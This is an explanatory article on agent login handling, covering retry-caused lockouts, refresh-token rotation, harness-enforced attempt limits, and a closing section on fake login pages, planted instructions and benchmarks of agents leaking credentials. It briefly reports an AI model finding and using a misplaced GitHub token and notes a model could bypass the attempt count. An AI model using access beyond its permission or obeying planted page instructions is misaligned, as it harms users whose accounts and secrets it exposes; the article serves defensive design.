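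However, a stored session exposes the account even when the agent isn't using it. If the agent needs five minutes a month to fetch a bill, a session that lasts all month is idle more than 99.9% of the time. During that time, a thief could copy the session cookie, or a hostile page that the agent opens for another task could direct the agent into the account.

The better choice depends on how often the agent needs the account and what someone could do with it. A stored session is very useful and carries little risk when an agent checks a customer's newspaper subscription every morning. By contrast, the agent rarely needs the electricity account, which contains bank details and a form for ending the contract. Signing out after each bill means about one login a month. Email is harder because an agent that sorts mail needs the account every day, but whoever controls the inbox can often reset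 the passwords of other accounts. If the email service offers a token that lets the agent read and sort messages but not send them, that is better than a stored session.

A harness could also keep the session but ask the customer before each new task uses it. The customer would decide each time without entering a password. ChatGPT Work's "Always ask" setting may come close to this. However, OpenAI says that by default ChatGPT asks before opening a new website, so it is unclear whether it would ask again in November about a site the customer approved in October.

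## Why is it dangerous to retry a login automatically?

When a web page fails to load, trying again often works, because the server may have been briefly overloaded or the connection may have dropped for a moment. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes retries as a way to survive such failures, provided the software waits longer between attempts so that it doesn't add to the overload. An agent can safely reload the electricity customer's list of bills after a dropped connection, because loading the page twice changes nothing in the account.

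A login attempt changes something on the supplier's website, which may count a failure, send a code or open a session each time. Waiting before a retry won't correct a wrong password. Amazon's article distinguishes server errors, which may clear up without any change to the request, from client errors, which indicate a problem with the request. Software shouldn't resend a request unchanged after a client error, and a rejected password is a client error. AWS's *Retries* documents a preview version of a toolkit that applies this distinction, for programmers who use Amazon's cloud services. The toolkit tries a request up to three times by default, but it never repeats one that failed authentication, because sending it again "cannot change the outcome".

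The distinction isn't perfect. Amazon points out that a large system may need time to spread a change to all its servers, so a request that fails with a client error can succeed a moment later. A supplier might therefore briefly reject a password that the customer has just set. That is a fair argument for a second attempt, but the agent usually can't tell from the error message that this is the reason, while the customer knows whether they just changed the password.

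### Failure counters and lockouts

Websites count failed sign-ins to limit password guessing. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow at most 100 consecutive failures with one password, or other sign-in method, on an account. The site must then disable that password, and the user has to go through a formal process to add a password to the account again. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the number of people who would need to recover their accounts. 100 guesses at a six-digit code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

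NIST allows lower limits, and many organizations use them. Microsoft publishes the defaults for Entra, which handles sign-ins for many employers. Fluent Commerce's *User Lockouts* explains the rules for users of its business software. Canada Post explains its rules for the general public, as does X's *Help with temporary account lock out*. Ping Identity's *Retry Limit Decision node* describes a component that companies can add to their own login process.

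| Service | Failures allowed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's ceiling | 100 in a row | The site disables the password |
| Microsoft Entra | 10 by default, or 3 in the version for US government bodies | A one-minute lock, with longer ones after further failures |
| Fluent Commerce | 5 | A 15-minute lock, measured from the last failure |
| Ping Identity's component | 3 by default | The company decides; in Ping Identity's example, the account locks |
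| Canada Post | 3 | A lock that the user can remove only by contacting the help desk |
| X | Not published | A lock of about an hour |

A single retry rarely locks an account by itself, but the agent doesn't know how many failures the site has already counted. Ping Identity recommends storing the count in the user's profile so that it carries over between visits until the user signs in successfully. If the user mistyped the password twice in the morning, the agent's first failure in the afternoon counts as the third.

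A lockout also makes later error messages misleading. X and Fluent Commerce reject even the correct password while the account is locked, and a program signing in to Fluent Commerce gets the same error as for a wrong password. If the agent locks the account with an old password and the customer then supplies the right one, the rejection makes it seem that the new password is wrong too. The customer may then reset a password that was fine, or the agent may start trying others.

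Waiting and trying again can prolong a lockout. Fluent Commerce measures its 15-minute lock from the last failure, so an agent that tried every 10 minutes could keep the account locked all day, if attempts made during the lock count as failures. In Entra, if the first sign-in after a lock also fails, the account locks again, and repeated locks grow longer. Microsoft doesn't disclose how quickly they grow, because attackers could use that information, so a developer can't calculate a safe interval between retries.

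Slow retries can reach even NIST's high ceiling of 100 failed attempts. Suppose an agent checks every hour for a new bill, and the customer has changed the password without updating the agent. If the agent makes three failed attempts each hour, the supplier will count 99 failures in 33 hours, and the agent will pass the ceiling in the 34th. Longer pauses would only postpone this, because what clears the count under NIST's guidelines is a successful sign-in. A customer who signed in personally once a day would keep the count at 72 or below, but people who leave a task to an agent have less reason to sign in themselves.

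Ordinary devices already lock people out of their accounts by retrying logins automatically. Dartmouth's *My account keeps getting locked out* lists saved passwords as one of the main causes of repeated lockouts after a password reset, because computers and phones keep submitting the old one. *What causes my account to get locked out?*, from TCU, another American university, says a phone can do this whenever it connects to email or the wireless network. X tells users of X Pro, an app for managing accounts, to close it completely if they keep getting locked out, because the open app may be causing the locks. An agent with an old password in its memory or settings could cause lockouts in the same way.

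### How one password becomes 18 submissions

Several parts of an agent may retry independently, and their attempts multiply. In an example from Amazon, a request passes through five services, and each tries three times. If the database at the end fails, it receives 243 times the normal load (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3). Amazon generally advises retrying at only one point in such a chain.

An agent can retry a login at three points. The client, the code that sends requests over the network, may repeat a failed request. The harness may repeat a tool call that returns an error. The model may then respond to the error by trying again.

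In a second hypothetical example, an agent has a stale password for the electricity account. The model tries to log in twice. The harness makes three calls for each try, and the client submits the password three times for each call, so the supplier receives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 submissions of the same wrong password. The model's context may show only two failed logins, so the model could report two attempts in good faith when the supplier has counted 18.

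Retries multiply across all the layers only if each layer treats the failure as worth retrying, and many clients don't. A service can reject a login with the status code 401, "unauthorized", which means the credential was missing or invalid. A client that followed the AWS rule would send the request only once. If the harness also recognized the code, only the model's two attempts would remain.

| Layers that retry | Submissions | Limits from the table above that they would reach, starting from zero |
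|---|---|---|
| Client, harness and model | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 | Canada Post, Fluent Commerce, Ping Identity's default, and Entra in some setups |
| Harness and model | 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 | Canada Post, Fluent Commerce and Ping Identity's default |
| Model only | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 | None |

Entra is a special case because it stores hashes of the last three wrong passwords and doesn't count the same one again, so 18 identical submissions would normally raise the counter by only one. This protection doesn't work with pass-through authentication, in which the employer's own servers check the password. It also doesn't help if the model varies the password, for instance by trying "heron&42" and then "Heron42", because each new guess counts.

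The client may still retry a rejected login if the rejection looks like a temporary fault. This can happen if a poorly designed site reports a wrong password as a server error, or if the supplier checks the password and counts the failure but the connection drops before the reply arrives. Some clients evidently retry even a plain 401. In *Stream error*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a Codex user reported the message "exceeded retry limit, last status: 401 Unauthorized". The user was signed in through ChatGPT, so the rejected requests probably carried a token and would not have counted as wrong passwords.

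An agent that works in a browser usually has fewer layers that can retry a login. The browser normally submits the form once per click, and many sites respond to a wrong password with an ordinary page that contains an error message. Because the click worked and a page loaded, the client and the harness detect no failure. Only the model can discover that the login failed, by reading the page. The main risk for the electricity customer is therefore that the model keeps trying. The full 18 submissions are more plausible when an agent signs in through a programming interface.

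### When a website treats the agent as an attacker

Repeated failures look like an attempt to guess a password, and websites may respond to that pattern before any fixed limit on failed attempts applies. Microsoft, for example, analyzes network traffic and unusual behavior, and Entra blocks the sign-ins it classifies as malicious. An agent that triggers this kind of block can't sign in even with the correct password.

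Entra also counts failures from familiar and unfamiliar locations separately. An agent in a cloud browser will probably count as unfamiliar, at least at first. Its failures may not stop the customer from signing in at home, but the agent is allowed few mistakes, because signing in from an unfamiliar location requires the correct password and few earlier lockouts from such locations. An agent in the customer's own browser benefits from a familiar location, but this also means its failures may lock out the customer.

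If the account belongs to an employer, the failures may also alert the security staff. *Entra ID Excessive Account Lockouts Detected*, from the security software company Elastic, describes a monitoring rule that checks every 15 minutes for large numbers of failed sign-ins to locked accounts. Elastic rates the alert high severity because attackers who guess passwords produce this pattern. An agent that keeps submitting a password after a lockout would produce it too, and someone would have to investigate.

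This kind of scoring may have blocked Grok Bot, SpaceXAI's agent, which works on its own remote computer. In *Grok Bot X login lock, limit not lifting*, a thread on the support forum of the programming tool Cursor, the user dreams1 complained that the agent kept opening and submitting the login page of the social network X. X then displayed a message on that computer saying it had temporarily limited the login, though the same account worked normally on the user's phone and other devices.

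On the bot's computer, X also rejected the user's password as incorrect, although the user had reset it the day before and was sure it was right. The limit was still in place after a day. A staff member replied that the team was tracking the issue, and suggested that the user start a new agent and log in personally instead of asking the agent to do it.

Nobody in the thread established the cause. The user believed that repeated submissions had damaged the reputation of the computer's network address, but didn't say how many attempts there were. In the steps the user reported, the agent submitted only a username. X's ordinary lockout doesn't fit well, because it should clear after about an hour and should stop the user from signing in anywhere. A limit on the device or its address would explain the pattern better. But X may have distrusted the computer from the first attempt because it was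 in a data center, in which case the retries made little difference.

Another reply, signed in the name of a second user's Grok Bot, described a similar block in which sign-in by password, phone and Google all failed. The second user got in after closing and reopening the browser on the bot's computer and clicking the Google login personally. This is evidence against a lasting block on that computer's address, but the fresh browser, the human click or the extra time could have solved the problem. A different participant suspected that the company had restricted such logins on purpose. The staff reply confirms that a problem existed but doesn't support any one of these explanations over the others.

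### Repeated codes and phone prompts

Retrying can also do harm when the password is correct. The electricity supplier sends a code to the customer's phone each time it accepts the password, and other services send a push notification asking the user to approve the sign-in. If the agent keeps restarting the login while the customer is in a meeting, the customer may come out to find several codes or approval requests.

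NIST describes "authentication fatigue" attacks, in which a criminal triggers many login requests until the user approves one just to make them stop. An agent that retries a login produces the same prompts without any bad intent, so when a stranger who has the password triggers the next one, the customer may assume the agent is having trouble again and approve it.

In response, NIST no longer accepts a sign-in method in which the user compares two values and taps to approve, because people tended to approve without comparing them. The user must instead transfer a code from one device to the other, so an absentminded tap is not enough. NIST also recommends that sites limit how many push notifications they send after the last successful sign-in.

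Unanswered sign-in prompts can also lock an account. Dartmouth uses Duo, a service that confirms sign-ins through a phone, and locks a user's Duo account after nine prompts without a response. The lock should last about 30 minutes. If an agent restarted the login every time a prompt expired, it could reach nine prompts while the user was in a meeting, and the user would then be unable to approve their own sign-ins.

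An agent that resubmits a used or expired one-time code can't succeed, and the attempt may still count as a failure. NIST forbids sites to reset the failure count when they generate a new code, so an agent that requests a new code but enters an old one from its context moves closer to a lockout each time.

Several codes can also confuse the customer. On some sites, a new code cancels the previous one, so if the agent requests a second code while the customer is typing the first, the customer gets an error. The agent might then respond by requesting a third code.

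### When the first attempt has already worked

A timeout means the software has stopped waiting for a reply. The Amazon Builders' Library warns that the request may already have taken effect on the website.

Suppose the agent submits the customer's password and one-time code, and the supplier accepts both and opens a session. The connection then drops before the next page arrives. If the harness automatically resubmits the form, the supplier rejects the code because it works only once. The agent reports a failed login, although the first attempt succeeded.

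The customer may also receive a security warning, because NIST allows a site that rejects a reused code to warn the user that an attacker may have signed in first. In this case the earlier sign-in was the agent's own, so the warning would be false. But a real theft could produce the same warning, so the customer can't safely dismiss it without finding out what the agent did.

If the supplier requires only a password, the second submission probably succeeds and opens a second session. The browser keeps the newer cookie, but the older session may remain valid until it expires, even after the customer signs out in that browser.

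Engineers avoid this sort of duplication by making operations idempotent, which means that repeating them has the same effect as performing them once. Reading a list of bills is usually idempotent. For operations that create something, some services let the client attach a unique label to a request, so the service can recognize and ignore a repeat. Amazon considers requests with side effects unsafe to retry unless they are idempotent. Ordinary login forms rarely guarantee this, so the agent needs to check whether it is already signed in before sending the password again.

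### A repeated refresh token can end the agent's access

A few wrong passwords usually won't lock an account, but repeating a single refresh token request can end an agent's access, even if the token was valid.

The reason is a safeguard called refresh-token rotation. It appears in RFC 9700, security guidance for OAuth that the IETF, a body that sets internet standards, published in January 2025. With rotation, each refresh token works only once, and the service replaces it every time the agent's software uses it. A retry can go wrong as follows:

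1. The agent's software sends refresh token A to the service and asks for a new access token.
2. The service issues the access token together with refresh token B. Token A is now invalid, but the service remembers that A and B belong to the same permission from the user.
3. The reply gets lost, so the software never receives B. It retries with A.
4. The service receives a token that it has already replaced. A thief may have copied A, or the rightful software may have repeated itself, and the service can't determine which.
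5. The service revokes B. The software now has no working refresh token, and the user must sign in and grant access again.

The IETF accepts this outcome in order to stop thieves. If an attacker and the legitimate software both had a copy of A, the second use of A would reveal the theft, and revoking B would cut off both.

The guidance doesn't require rotation everywhere. Public clients are programs that can't keep a secret of their own, such as an app on a customer's computer. For these, the service must either rotate refresh tokens or tie each one cryptographically to the copy of the program that received it. Tying makes a stolen token useless elsewhere without making every retry suspicious, but the service chooses which method to use.

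Faults of this kind are better documented than the Grok Bot case because developers described the causes when they changed the code. OpenAI's Codex, for example, used to treat expired, revoked and already used refresh tokens as temporary faults and retry them repeatedly. In November 2025, *Improved token refresh handling to address "Re-connecting" behavior (#6231)* separated permanent errors from temporary ones and added messages with instructions to log out and sign in again.

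Even without a retry, two copies of an agent that share a saved login can also send a used token. The first copy exchanges token A for token B, and the second, which read the saved file earlier, still sends A. A later Codex change, *Fixed a hole in token refresh logic for app server (#11802)*, addressed continued reports from users whose refresh token "was already used". Codex already reloaded the saved login after a rejection and requested new tokens only if no other copy had updated it. The change closed two gaps in that procedure.

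Old copies of the file cause the same trouble. According to OpenAI, Codex refreshes its login if the last refresh was more than about eight days ago, then writes the new tokens to the file. OpenAI tells people who run Codex on automated machines to keep the updated file for the next run. A machine that restored the original file before every run could send a token that Codex had already exchanged.

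A similar fault in a tool from Clerk, a company that provides sign-in software, shows how a program's reaction to an error can add to the damage. *fix(auth): recover from concurrent session refreshes* (wyattjoh, 2026) explains that two copies of the tool could start from the same expired session and both try to refresh it. The first succeeded and saved new credentials. The second got an invalid-token error, treated the login as no longer valid and deleted the saved credentials, including the new ones. The user then had to sign in again.

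## What should an agent do when a login fails?

After a failed login, an agent should stop submitting the form until it knows what happened. Most failures then need a decision or some information from the user. The procedure has five steps:

1. Stop submitting. The harness blocks further logins to the account, including those by other agents working for the same user.
2. Read the site's response. The harness records the status code and any stated waiting time, and the model reads the message on the page.
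3. Check whether the login succeeded after all. The agent opens a page that only a signed-in user can see, such as the electricity customer's list of bills.
4. Classify the failure.
5. Take the permitted next step for that kind of failure, which is usually to report it or hand the browser to the user.

The agent checks whether it is signed in before classifying the failure, because the login may have worked even if the reply got lost. If the bills appear, the agent can carry on.

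If the login form appears instead, the login may still have succeeded. The site sends the session cookie in its reply to the submitted form, so if that reply is lost, the site may have opened a session that the browser can't use. The agent should then report that it doesn't know whether the login succeeded. Some sites list recent logins in the account settings, where the user can check.

### What the status code reveals

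Every reply from a website carries a three-digit status code. In the IETF standard *HTTP Semantics*, which defines the common codes, 400 to 499 mean that the problem seems to be with the request, and 500 to 599 mean that it is with the server.

A 401 error means that the credential is missing or invalid, and the IETF's HTTP standard lets a program try again with a new one. If the program has already tried to sign in and gets the same demand for credentials, it should show the site's reply to the user. A 403 error means that the site understood the request but refuses it. The program should not automatically repeat that request with the same credential, and a different password may not help either, because the refusal may have nothing to do with credentials.

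These rules work best when an agent signs in through a programming interface. Login forms usually use cookies, which the standard's sign-in scheme doesn't cover, so an agent in a browser has to rely mainly on the text on the page.

Nottingham and Fielding (2012), in *Additional HTTP Status Codes*, define status code 429 for a user who has sent too many requests. The site may include a Retry-After header that gives a waiting time, which is 3,600 seconds in their example. They let each site decide how to count requests and recognize users, so an agent can't calculate how close it is to the limit. They also allow a busy site to drop connections without sending a 429. A dropped connection at a login page may therefore be due to a rate limit, even though it looks like a network fault.

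The meaning of a server error depends on whether the agent has already submitted the password. If the login page fails to load with a 503, which signals temporary overload or maintenance, the agent hasn't sent the password yet and can reload the page later. A 504 means one server timed out waiting for another. If the agent receives a 504 after submitting the form, the second server may already have checked the password and counted a failed attempt.

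Login forms normally send the password in a type of request called POST. The IETF advises programs not to repeat a POST request automatically unless they know that repeating it is harmless or can tell that the first one never took effect. A program can rarely be sure of either with a login form. The IETF also advises that if an automatic retry fails, the program should not automatically try again.

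### The next step for each kind of failure

| Failure | How it may appear | Permitted next step |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected password | A 401, or a page that reports a wrong email address or password | Report it. Try again only after the user corrects the login or decides to repeat it. |
| Missing or expired code | A page that requests a code or refuses the one entered | Wait for the user to enter a current code. Request a new one only when the user is ready. |
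| CAPTCHA | A puzzle or a request to prove that the visitor is human | Hand the browser to the user. |
| "Too many attempts" with a stated wait | A 429 with Retry-After, or a message on the page | Submit nothing during the wait. Afterward, ask the user before one more attempt. |
| Lockout | A message that the account is locked | Stop every agent on the account. The user follows the site's recovery process. |
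| Server error before submission | A 503 or similar code while the login page loads | Reload the page after a pause, a limited number of times. |
| Timeout after submission | No reply, or a 502 or 504 | Check whether the login succeeded. If that remains unclear, report an unknown result. |
| Expired access token | A 401 with the error "invalid_token" | Use the refresh token once, then repeat the original request. |

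After a "too many attempts" message, an agent needs the user's help before it tries to log in again, even if it has waited, because waiting doesn't correct a wrong password. The exception is a 429 error that arrives while the login page is loading, before the agent has sent any password. The agent can then wait and reload the page by itself.

An expired access token is different because the agent's software can normally renew its access without a password. *Refresh Tokens*, an online guide to OAuth, describes how the program recognizes the "invalid_token" error, uses its refresh token to get a new access token and repeats the original request. Even a request that changes something in the account is safe to repeat, because a 401 response means that the service did not carry it out the first time.

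If the refresh request fails with "invalid_grant", the agent has to ask the user to sign in. That error covers refresh tokens that are invalid, expired or revoked, according to the OAuth definition reproduced in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*.

A lost connection during the refresh is harder to handle, because sending the same refresh token twice can end the agent's access at some services, while others allow it. WorkOS's *Session resilience* describes a 30-second grace period in the company's sign-in product, AuthKit, during which a reused token returns the same new tokens as the first exchange. After that, the old token produces an "invalid_grant" error. Developers need to know how a service treats reused tokens before they let the harness repeat a refresh.

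### A limit the model cannot reset

The harness should count login attempts, outside the model's control. Telling the model to try only once isn't enough, because it may not follow the instruction and a second agent won't have a record of the first agent's attempt.

The harness has to count failed logins per account. If it counted them per task or conversation, restarting either would allow another attempt. It should also identify the account by a fixed label, such as "Home electricity" in the password manager. If it used the username the model types, a small change in spelling would start a new count.

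AWS recommends a similar arrangement for agents in general. Its *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* describes a limit on retries within each run and a shared counter for all the runs in progress. A policy outside the agent checks the counter and refuses further retries once the total reaches the limit. AWS warns developers not to assume that a limit on each run protects the whole system. The shared counter is meant to control large numbers of retries during widespread failures, but a login needs a much lower limit and a separate count for each account.

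In the following pseudocode, `attempts` starts at 0 and `allowed` starts at 1 for each account. The harness calls `sign_in` only after confirming that the user permits the login.

```
sign_in(account):
    lock(account)                      # other agents wait here
    if signed_in(account):
        result = SIGNED_IN
    else if attempts[account] >= allowed[account]:
        result = ASK_USER
    else:
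        attempts[account] += 1         # saved before sending
        reply = submit_once(account)   # user enters any code
        if signed_in(account):
            attempts[account] = 0
            allowed[account] = 1
            result = SIGNED_IN
        else:
            result = classify(reply)   # a row of the table
    unlock(account)
    return result

user_taps_try_once_more(account):
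    lock(account)
    allowed[account] = attempts[account] + 1
    unlock(account)
```

The lock lets only one agent at a time work on the login. Without it, two agents could both read a count of 0 and both submit the password. The lock also keeps a second agent from requesting a new code while the user is typing the first. The harness needs to limit how long an agent waits for a code, so that an absent user doesn't hold up the other agents indefinitely.

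The program saves the new count before it sends the password. If the harness crashes halfway through, the attempt still counts and the next call goes to the user.

Only a successful new login resets the count to 0. An agent in another browser may still have an old session open, but that doesn't prove the saved password works. If an old session could reset the count, a second agent could keep submitting an outdated password. For the same reason, `signed_in` has to be a check that the harness runs, such as loading the list of bills, rather than model output saying the login worked.

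Tapping the button several times still allows only one more attempt, because each tap sets the limit to the number of attempts already made plus one.

The count is accurate only if `submit_once` submits once, so developers have to switch off retries in the client and in any script that operates the browser. They can't rely on the default settings. F7502, a developer who used the Resty library to send web requests, reported that it retried every type of request and had caused problems in the developer's system by repeating a POST request. The maintainers offered to change the default in the next major version. In an earlier draft about retries, Nottingham observed that some clients repeat requests automatically and inconsistently, so a website can't assume it will receive a request only once.

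A browser opens a sign-in link with GET, the type of request normally used for reading a page. Safari already repeats GET requests automatically in some situations, according to a message quoted by Zata Amni in a discussion of browser retries. If a site accepts a sign-in link only once, the repeat could fail even though the first request worked. The harness should check for a session here too before it reports a failure.

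If the customer has typed the password into the chat, the model can also get around the count by entering the password with ordinary keystrokes or putting it in a script instead of calling `sign_in`. The limit is much easier to enforce reliably when a credential broker holds the password and releases it only through this function. Otherwise, the harness has to detect password fields and block the form's submission.

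### The electricity bill again

Suppose the customer changed their password for the supplier's site last week but forgot to update the password manager. On the morning of November 12, two agents reach the login form, one to fetch the bill and the other to compare tariffs. The customer has allowed both to sign in.

| Event | `attempts` | `allowed` | Failures the supplier has counted |
|---|---|---|---|
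| Both agents find that the session has expired | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The first agent's harness submits the old password | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The second agent calls `sign_in` and gets ASK_USER | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The customer updates the saved password and taps "Try once more" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The harness submits the new password and the customer enters the code | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the supplier clears its count after a successful login. The supplier receives the wrong password once, even though two agents needed the account. After the rejection, the customer might receive this message:

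> Your electricity supplier rejected the saved login "Home electricity" at 09:14. I tried it once and stopped, so I haven't downloaded the bill yet. Have you changed the password recently? You can update it in your password manager and choose "Try once more", or sign in yourself.

The message doesn't say the password is wrong, because the supplier reported only that the email address or password didn't match. It includes the number of attempts because a customer who has also mistyped the password today may be close to a lockout. The harness should supply that number from its own count.

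If the connection had dropped after the customer entered the code, the harness would first have tried to load the list of bills. The task would continue if the list appeared, but if a login form appeared instead, `attempts` would stay at 2, because this was the second submission, and the customer would learn that the result was unknown.

### What AWS, Xquik and Kernel do

AWS advises developers to retry when an agent fails because of a temporary infrastructure fault or a limit on calls to the model, but not when the cause is an authentication error, invalid input or refused permission. Once the retries run out, it recommends a fallback or human review.

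This sorting gives the right answer for a rejected password, but developers need to adapt it for other login failures. A timeout after the agent submits a login looks temporary, so a simple two-way sort would let the agent retry even though the first attempt may have succeeded. AWS also suggests trying another tool when a tool call fails. Login failures should be an exception, because another tool could mean another way into the account, like the misplaced GitHub token that Claude Opus 4.6 found and used.

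Xquik, a service for automating accounts on X, makes a similar distinction. Its *Bulk retry X accounts* (July 2026 version) describes a button that clears failures labeled "transient" or "automated", making the affected accounts eligible for the next automatic login. The button doesn't change accounts that need a new password or a security check, and the user has to resolve a lock or suspension on X first. Clearing the failures requires confirmation and doesn't start a login immediately.

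Xquik doesn't define "automated". If it means X blocked the login because it came from software, clearing the failure could lead to another block. The user should find out why X rejected the login before allowing another attempt.

Kernel, which runs browsers in the cloud for agents, lets more happen automatically. According to Kernel's *Connection Lifecycle* (May 2026 version), the service checks whether a saved session is still signed in. It does this every hour by default, according to Kernel's *Get auth connection*, and can do it as often as every five minutes on the most expensive plan. If the session has expired, Kernel signs in again in the background, provided it has a stored credential and the login doesn't need a person. It saves credentials after each successful login unless the developer turns this off.

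When a login attempt fails, Kernel tries again, waiting longer each time. After repeated failures it stops and returns an error code, such as "credentials_invalid" if the site rejected the login. Its documentation doesn't give the number of attempts or list an exception for rejected passwords. An older version of its FAQ, from January 2026, listed invalid credentials among the common reasons a login fails after several attempts. Kernel may stop early after a clear rejection, but its documentation gives developers no reason to rely on that.

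If a login keeps failing, Kernel eventually stops retrying, changes the connection to a state called NEEDS_AUTH and requires a new login session. This should prevent an outdated password from producing failures every hour for days. But several attempts before that point could still lock an account at a site with a limit of three failed attempts. Kernel's error codes already separate rejected credentials from CAPTCHAs and blocked browsers, so it could presumably stop after the first rejection and retry only after other faults.

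For a site that sends codes by text message, Kernel suggests switching to an authenticator app and storing the app's secret with the credential. Kernel can then generate the codes itself, and it retries with a new code if one expires. This lets the agent log in without the user, but the second factor no longer shows that the account holder is present.

Two other companies involve the user sooner. LINE's *How to handle auto login failure* recommends that if automatic login to its messaging service fails, developers turn it off for the next attempt and prompt the user, because the user would otherwise keep failing. TesterArmy, whose agents test software, tells users to confirm a rejected credential in a normal browser, update the saved copy and check whether the account is locked before they run the test again. Confirming the credential in a browser is another login attempt and carries a small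 risk, so on a customer's real account it would be better to check for a lock first.

### Signing in again while the user is away

The main objection to this procedure is that it seems to rule out agents that work overnight. Kernel says most sessions last for days before they expire, so an agent with a daily task will often be signed out. If the task then has to wait until the user wakes up, delegating it loses much of its benefit. Asking every time would also produce frequent requests, which people learn to approve without reading.

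A user who wants an agent to work unattended needs it to sign in again when a session expires. An expired session is not a failed login, because the site hasn't rejected the password and the account's attempt count is at 0. With the user's permission, the agent can sign in once in the background and stay within the attempt limit. The need to work unattended is a weak argument for automatic retries, since resubmitting a password the site has just rejected would seldom help.

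Waiting after a rejected login matters little if a bill arrives eight hours late, but an agent might need to send a meter reading before midnight. It would be better to find the problem earlier. The agent could check its access in the afternoon, while the customer is available, and report an expired session then. For services that use OAuth, *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) proposes a way for a service to provide the expiration times of a refresh token and the user's authorization, so an agent could ask for renewal in advance. The proposal was still a draft in May 2026, and it wouldn't help with ordinary login forms.

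The user's permission also shouldn't cover every password prompt. Google Cloud, for example, requires some users who haven't entered their password or completed multifactor authentication in the last 15 minutes to do so before sensitive actions. This is meant to stop someone with a stolen cookie from impersonating the user, and an agent that answered the prompt automatically would defeat that protection.

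One automatic login while the user is away is therefore defensible under these conditions:

- The user has given standing permission that names the account, the task and an end date.
- The session ended at about the usual time. A much earlier sign-out may mean that the user closed all sessions because something looked wrong.
- The site requires the password because the session expired, and not to approve a sensitive action.
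- A credential broker fills in the saved password at the saved address, and the account's shared count is at 0.
- The site doesn't require a CAPTCHA, a phone approval or a code that only the user receives.

The electricity customer's account doesn't meet the last condition because the supplier sends a code to the customer's phone. An agent using 1Password for Claude also can't log in unattended, because the customer has to approve each new session.

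A second automatic submission is justified only if the harness can show that the first password never reached the site. This could be the case if the browser failed to connect, or if the site returned a 408, meaning it did not receive the complete request in time. The IETF's advice allows one retry in such a case, but not another if that retry fails. The pseudocode above omits this exception and asks the user, which is simpler and does little harm when the task can wait until morning.

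## Do the safeguards hold when a web page tries to deceive the agent?

The electricity customer's agent may also come across pages and messages that criminals designed to mislead it. How well the safeguards hold depends on what the criminal wants.

A criminal who wants the customer's password can copy the supplier's login page and wait for someone to fill it in. To get a secret the agent already has, such as a token in its context, the criminal can plant instructions in a web page or email telling the agent to send it. If the agent is already signed in to an account, the criminal doesn't need the password, because planted instructions can direct the agent to forward emails or change a payment.

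| Attack | What helps | What does little |
|---|---|---|
| A false login page collects the password | A password manager that fills in logins only on the saved site; a check of the address | Hiding the password from the model, if the customer then types it into the false page |
| Planted instructions ask for a stored secret | Keeping secrets out of the context, memory and files; limits on where the agent can send data | Matching the site to the saved login, because the secret can leave in a message or web address |
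| Planted instructions direct the agent to act in an open account | Confirmations that software enforces; limited tokens; signing out of accounts the task doesn't need | Anything that only protects the password |

### Tests with false login pages

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with made-up account details and tools for opening pages and submitting forms. In each of 512 scenarios, the user gave the agent a web address and asked it to sign in to a named service. Half the scenarios used the genuine page. Each of the others had one of eight faults, such as a misspelled address, an address with a different ending or a certificate warning. The researchers counted a leak only when the agent submitted account details.

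Claude Sonnet 5 leaked details in 19.9% of the scenarios with a fault, the lowest rate of the seven. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 31.2%, GPT-5.6 Luna in 49.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in 76.7%. If the false site asked for identity and financial details on a second page after the login, the agents entered those too.

The test ra these rates by using fictional services and, in half of the scenarios, not telling the model the service's official address. In those scenarios, the model couldn't have known that a bank's real address ended in ".example" and not ".invalid". When the researchers supplied the official address and told the model to compare it with the page, the leak rate was 12% for Opus 4.8, down from 46.9% with no added guidance. For Llama it was still 71.9%.

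One of the eight faults in the test was also the genuine address without encryption. Someone on the same network could read a password sent this way, but the page isn't false. Each of the seven models submitted details in more than 80% of these cases. Excluding them, the leak rate calculated from the paper's figures is about 10% for Sonnet 5 and 23% for Opus 4.8.

A false login can also interrupt a task that doesn't require signing in. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied 80 real web pages and added a pop-up that made login look necessary to continue. Across 1,175 ordinary tasks, agents clicked through to the false login page 93% of the time on average and entered private details 86% of the time. The four models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were well behind the newest ones when the paper came out in August 2026. The researchers also put the private details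 in the model's context at the start, which a password manager or secure form avoids.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScamWorld*, found far less disclosure. They rebuilt 363 scam websites and sent agents running on six models there with everyday requests. The agents went along with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. When the user's request contained a password, code or recovery phrase, no agent submitted it.

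Differences between models can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-5.6 Luna was in both tests. It gave account details to about half of Ahmed and colleagues' faulty pages, but fell for only 6% of the credential phishing in ScamWorld. Differences between the pages probably matter more. Wu and colleagues designed every scam site to show a sign of fraud before the final step, and hiding the web address from the agents barely changed the results, which suggests that the agents mostly judged the page's content. In CredLeakBench, the content often looked normal and only the address was wrong. A copy of the electricity supplier's login page would pose the same problem, so the more worrying results from CredLeakBench are the better guide here.

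Ahmed and colleagues also tested agents that were sorting an inbox and had no instruction to sign in anywhere. Leaks were rarer, at 1.8% for both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, but Opus submitted no form for 88.3% of the genuine requests. The paper counts these as false refusals. For a login, however, leaving the form empty and telling the user about the message may be right, because the user never agreed to sign in.

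### Checking the destination

A password manager that matches the page to the saved website avoids much of this problem, however convincing a copy looks, but it catches only differences in the parts of the address it compares. Ahmed and colleagues found that models told to verify the address usually compared the site's name and overlooked the missing encryption. Even with a tool that checked addresses for them, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 each leaked details in 12.5% of the false cases. The share of cases with an unencrypted page was also 12.5%, so those pages may account for all the remaining leaks. A password manager that compared only names would make the same mistake, so password managers should also refuse to fill in a login saved for an encrypted page when the current page is unencrypted.

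A match can't rule out that an attacker has taken over part of the supplier's genuine website. The match can also fail on a genuine page, for instance if the supplier moves its login to a new domain. The customer may then copy the password by hand, which is also what an attacker with a fake page needs them to do. After a failed match, the customer should therefore check the supplier's address independently before doing anything else.

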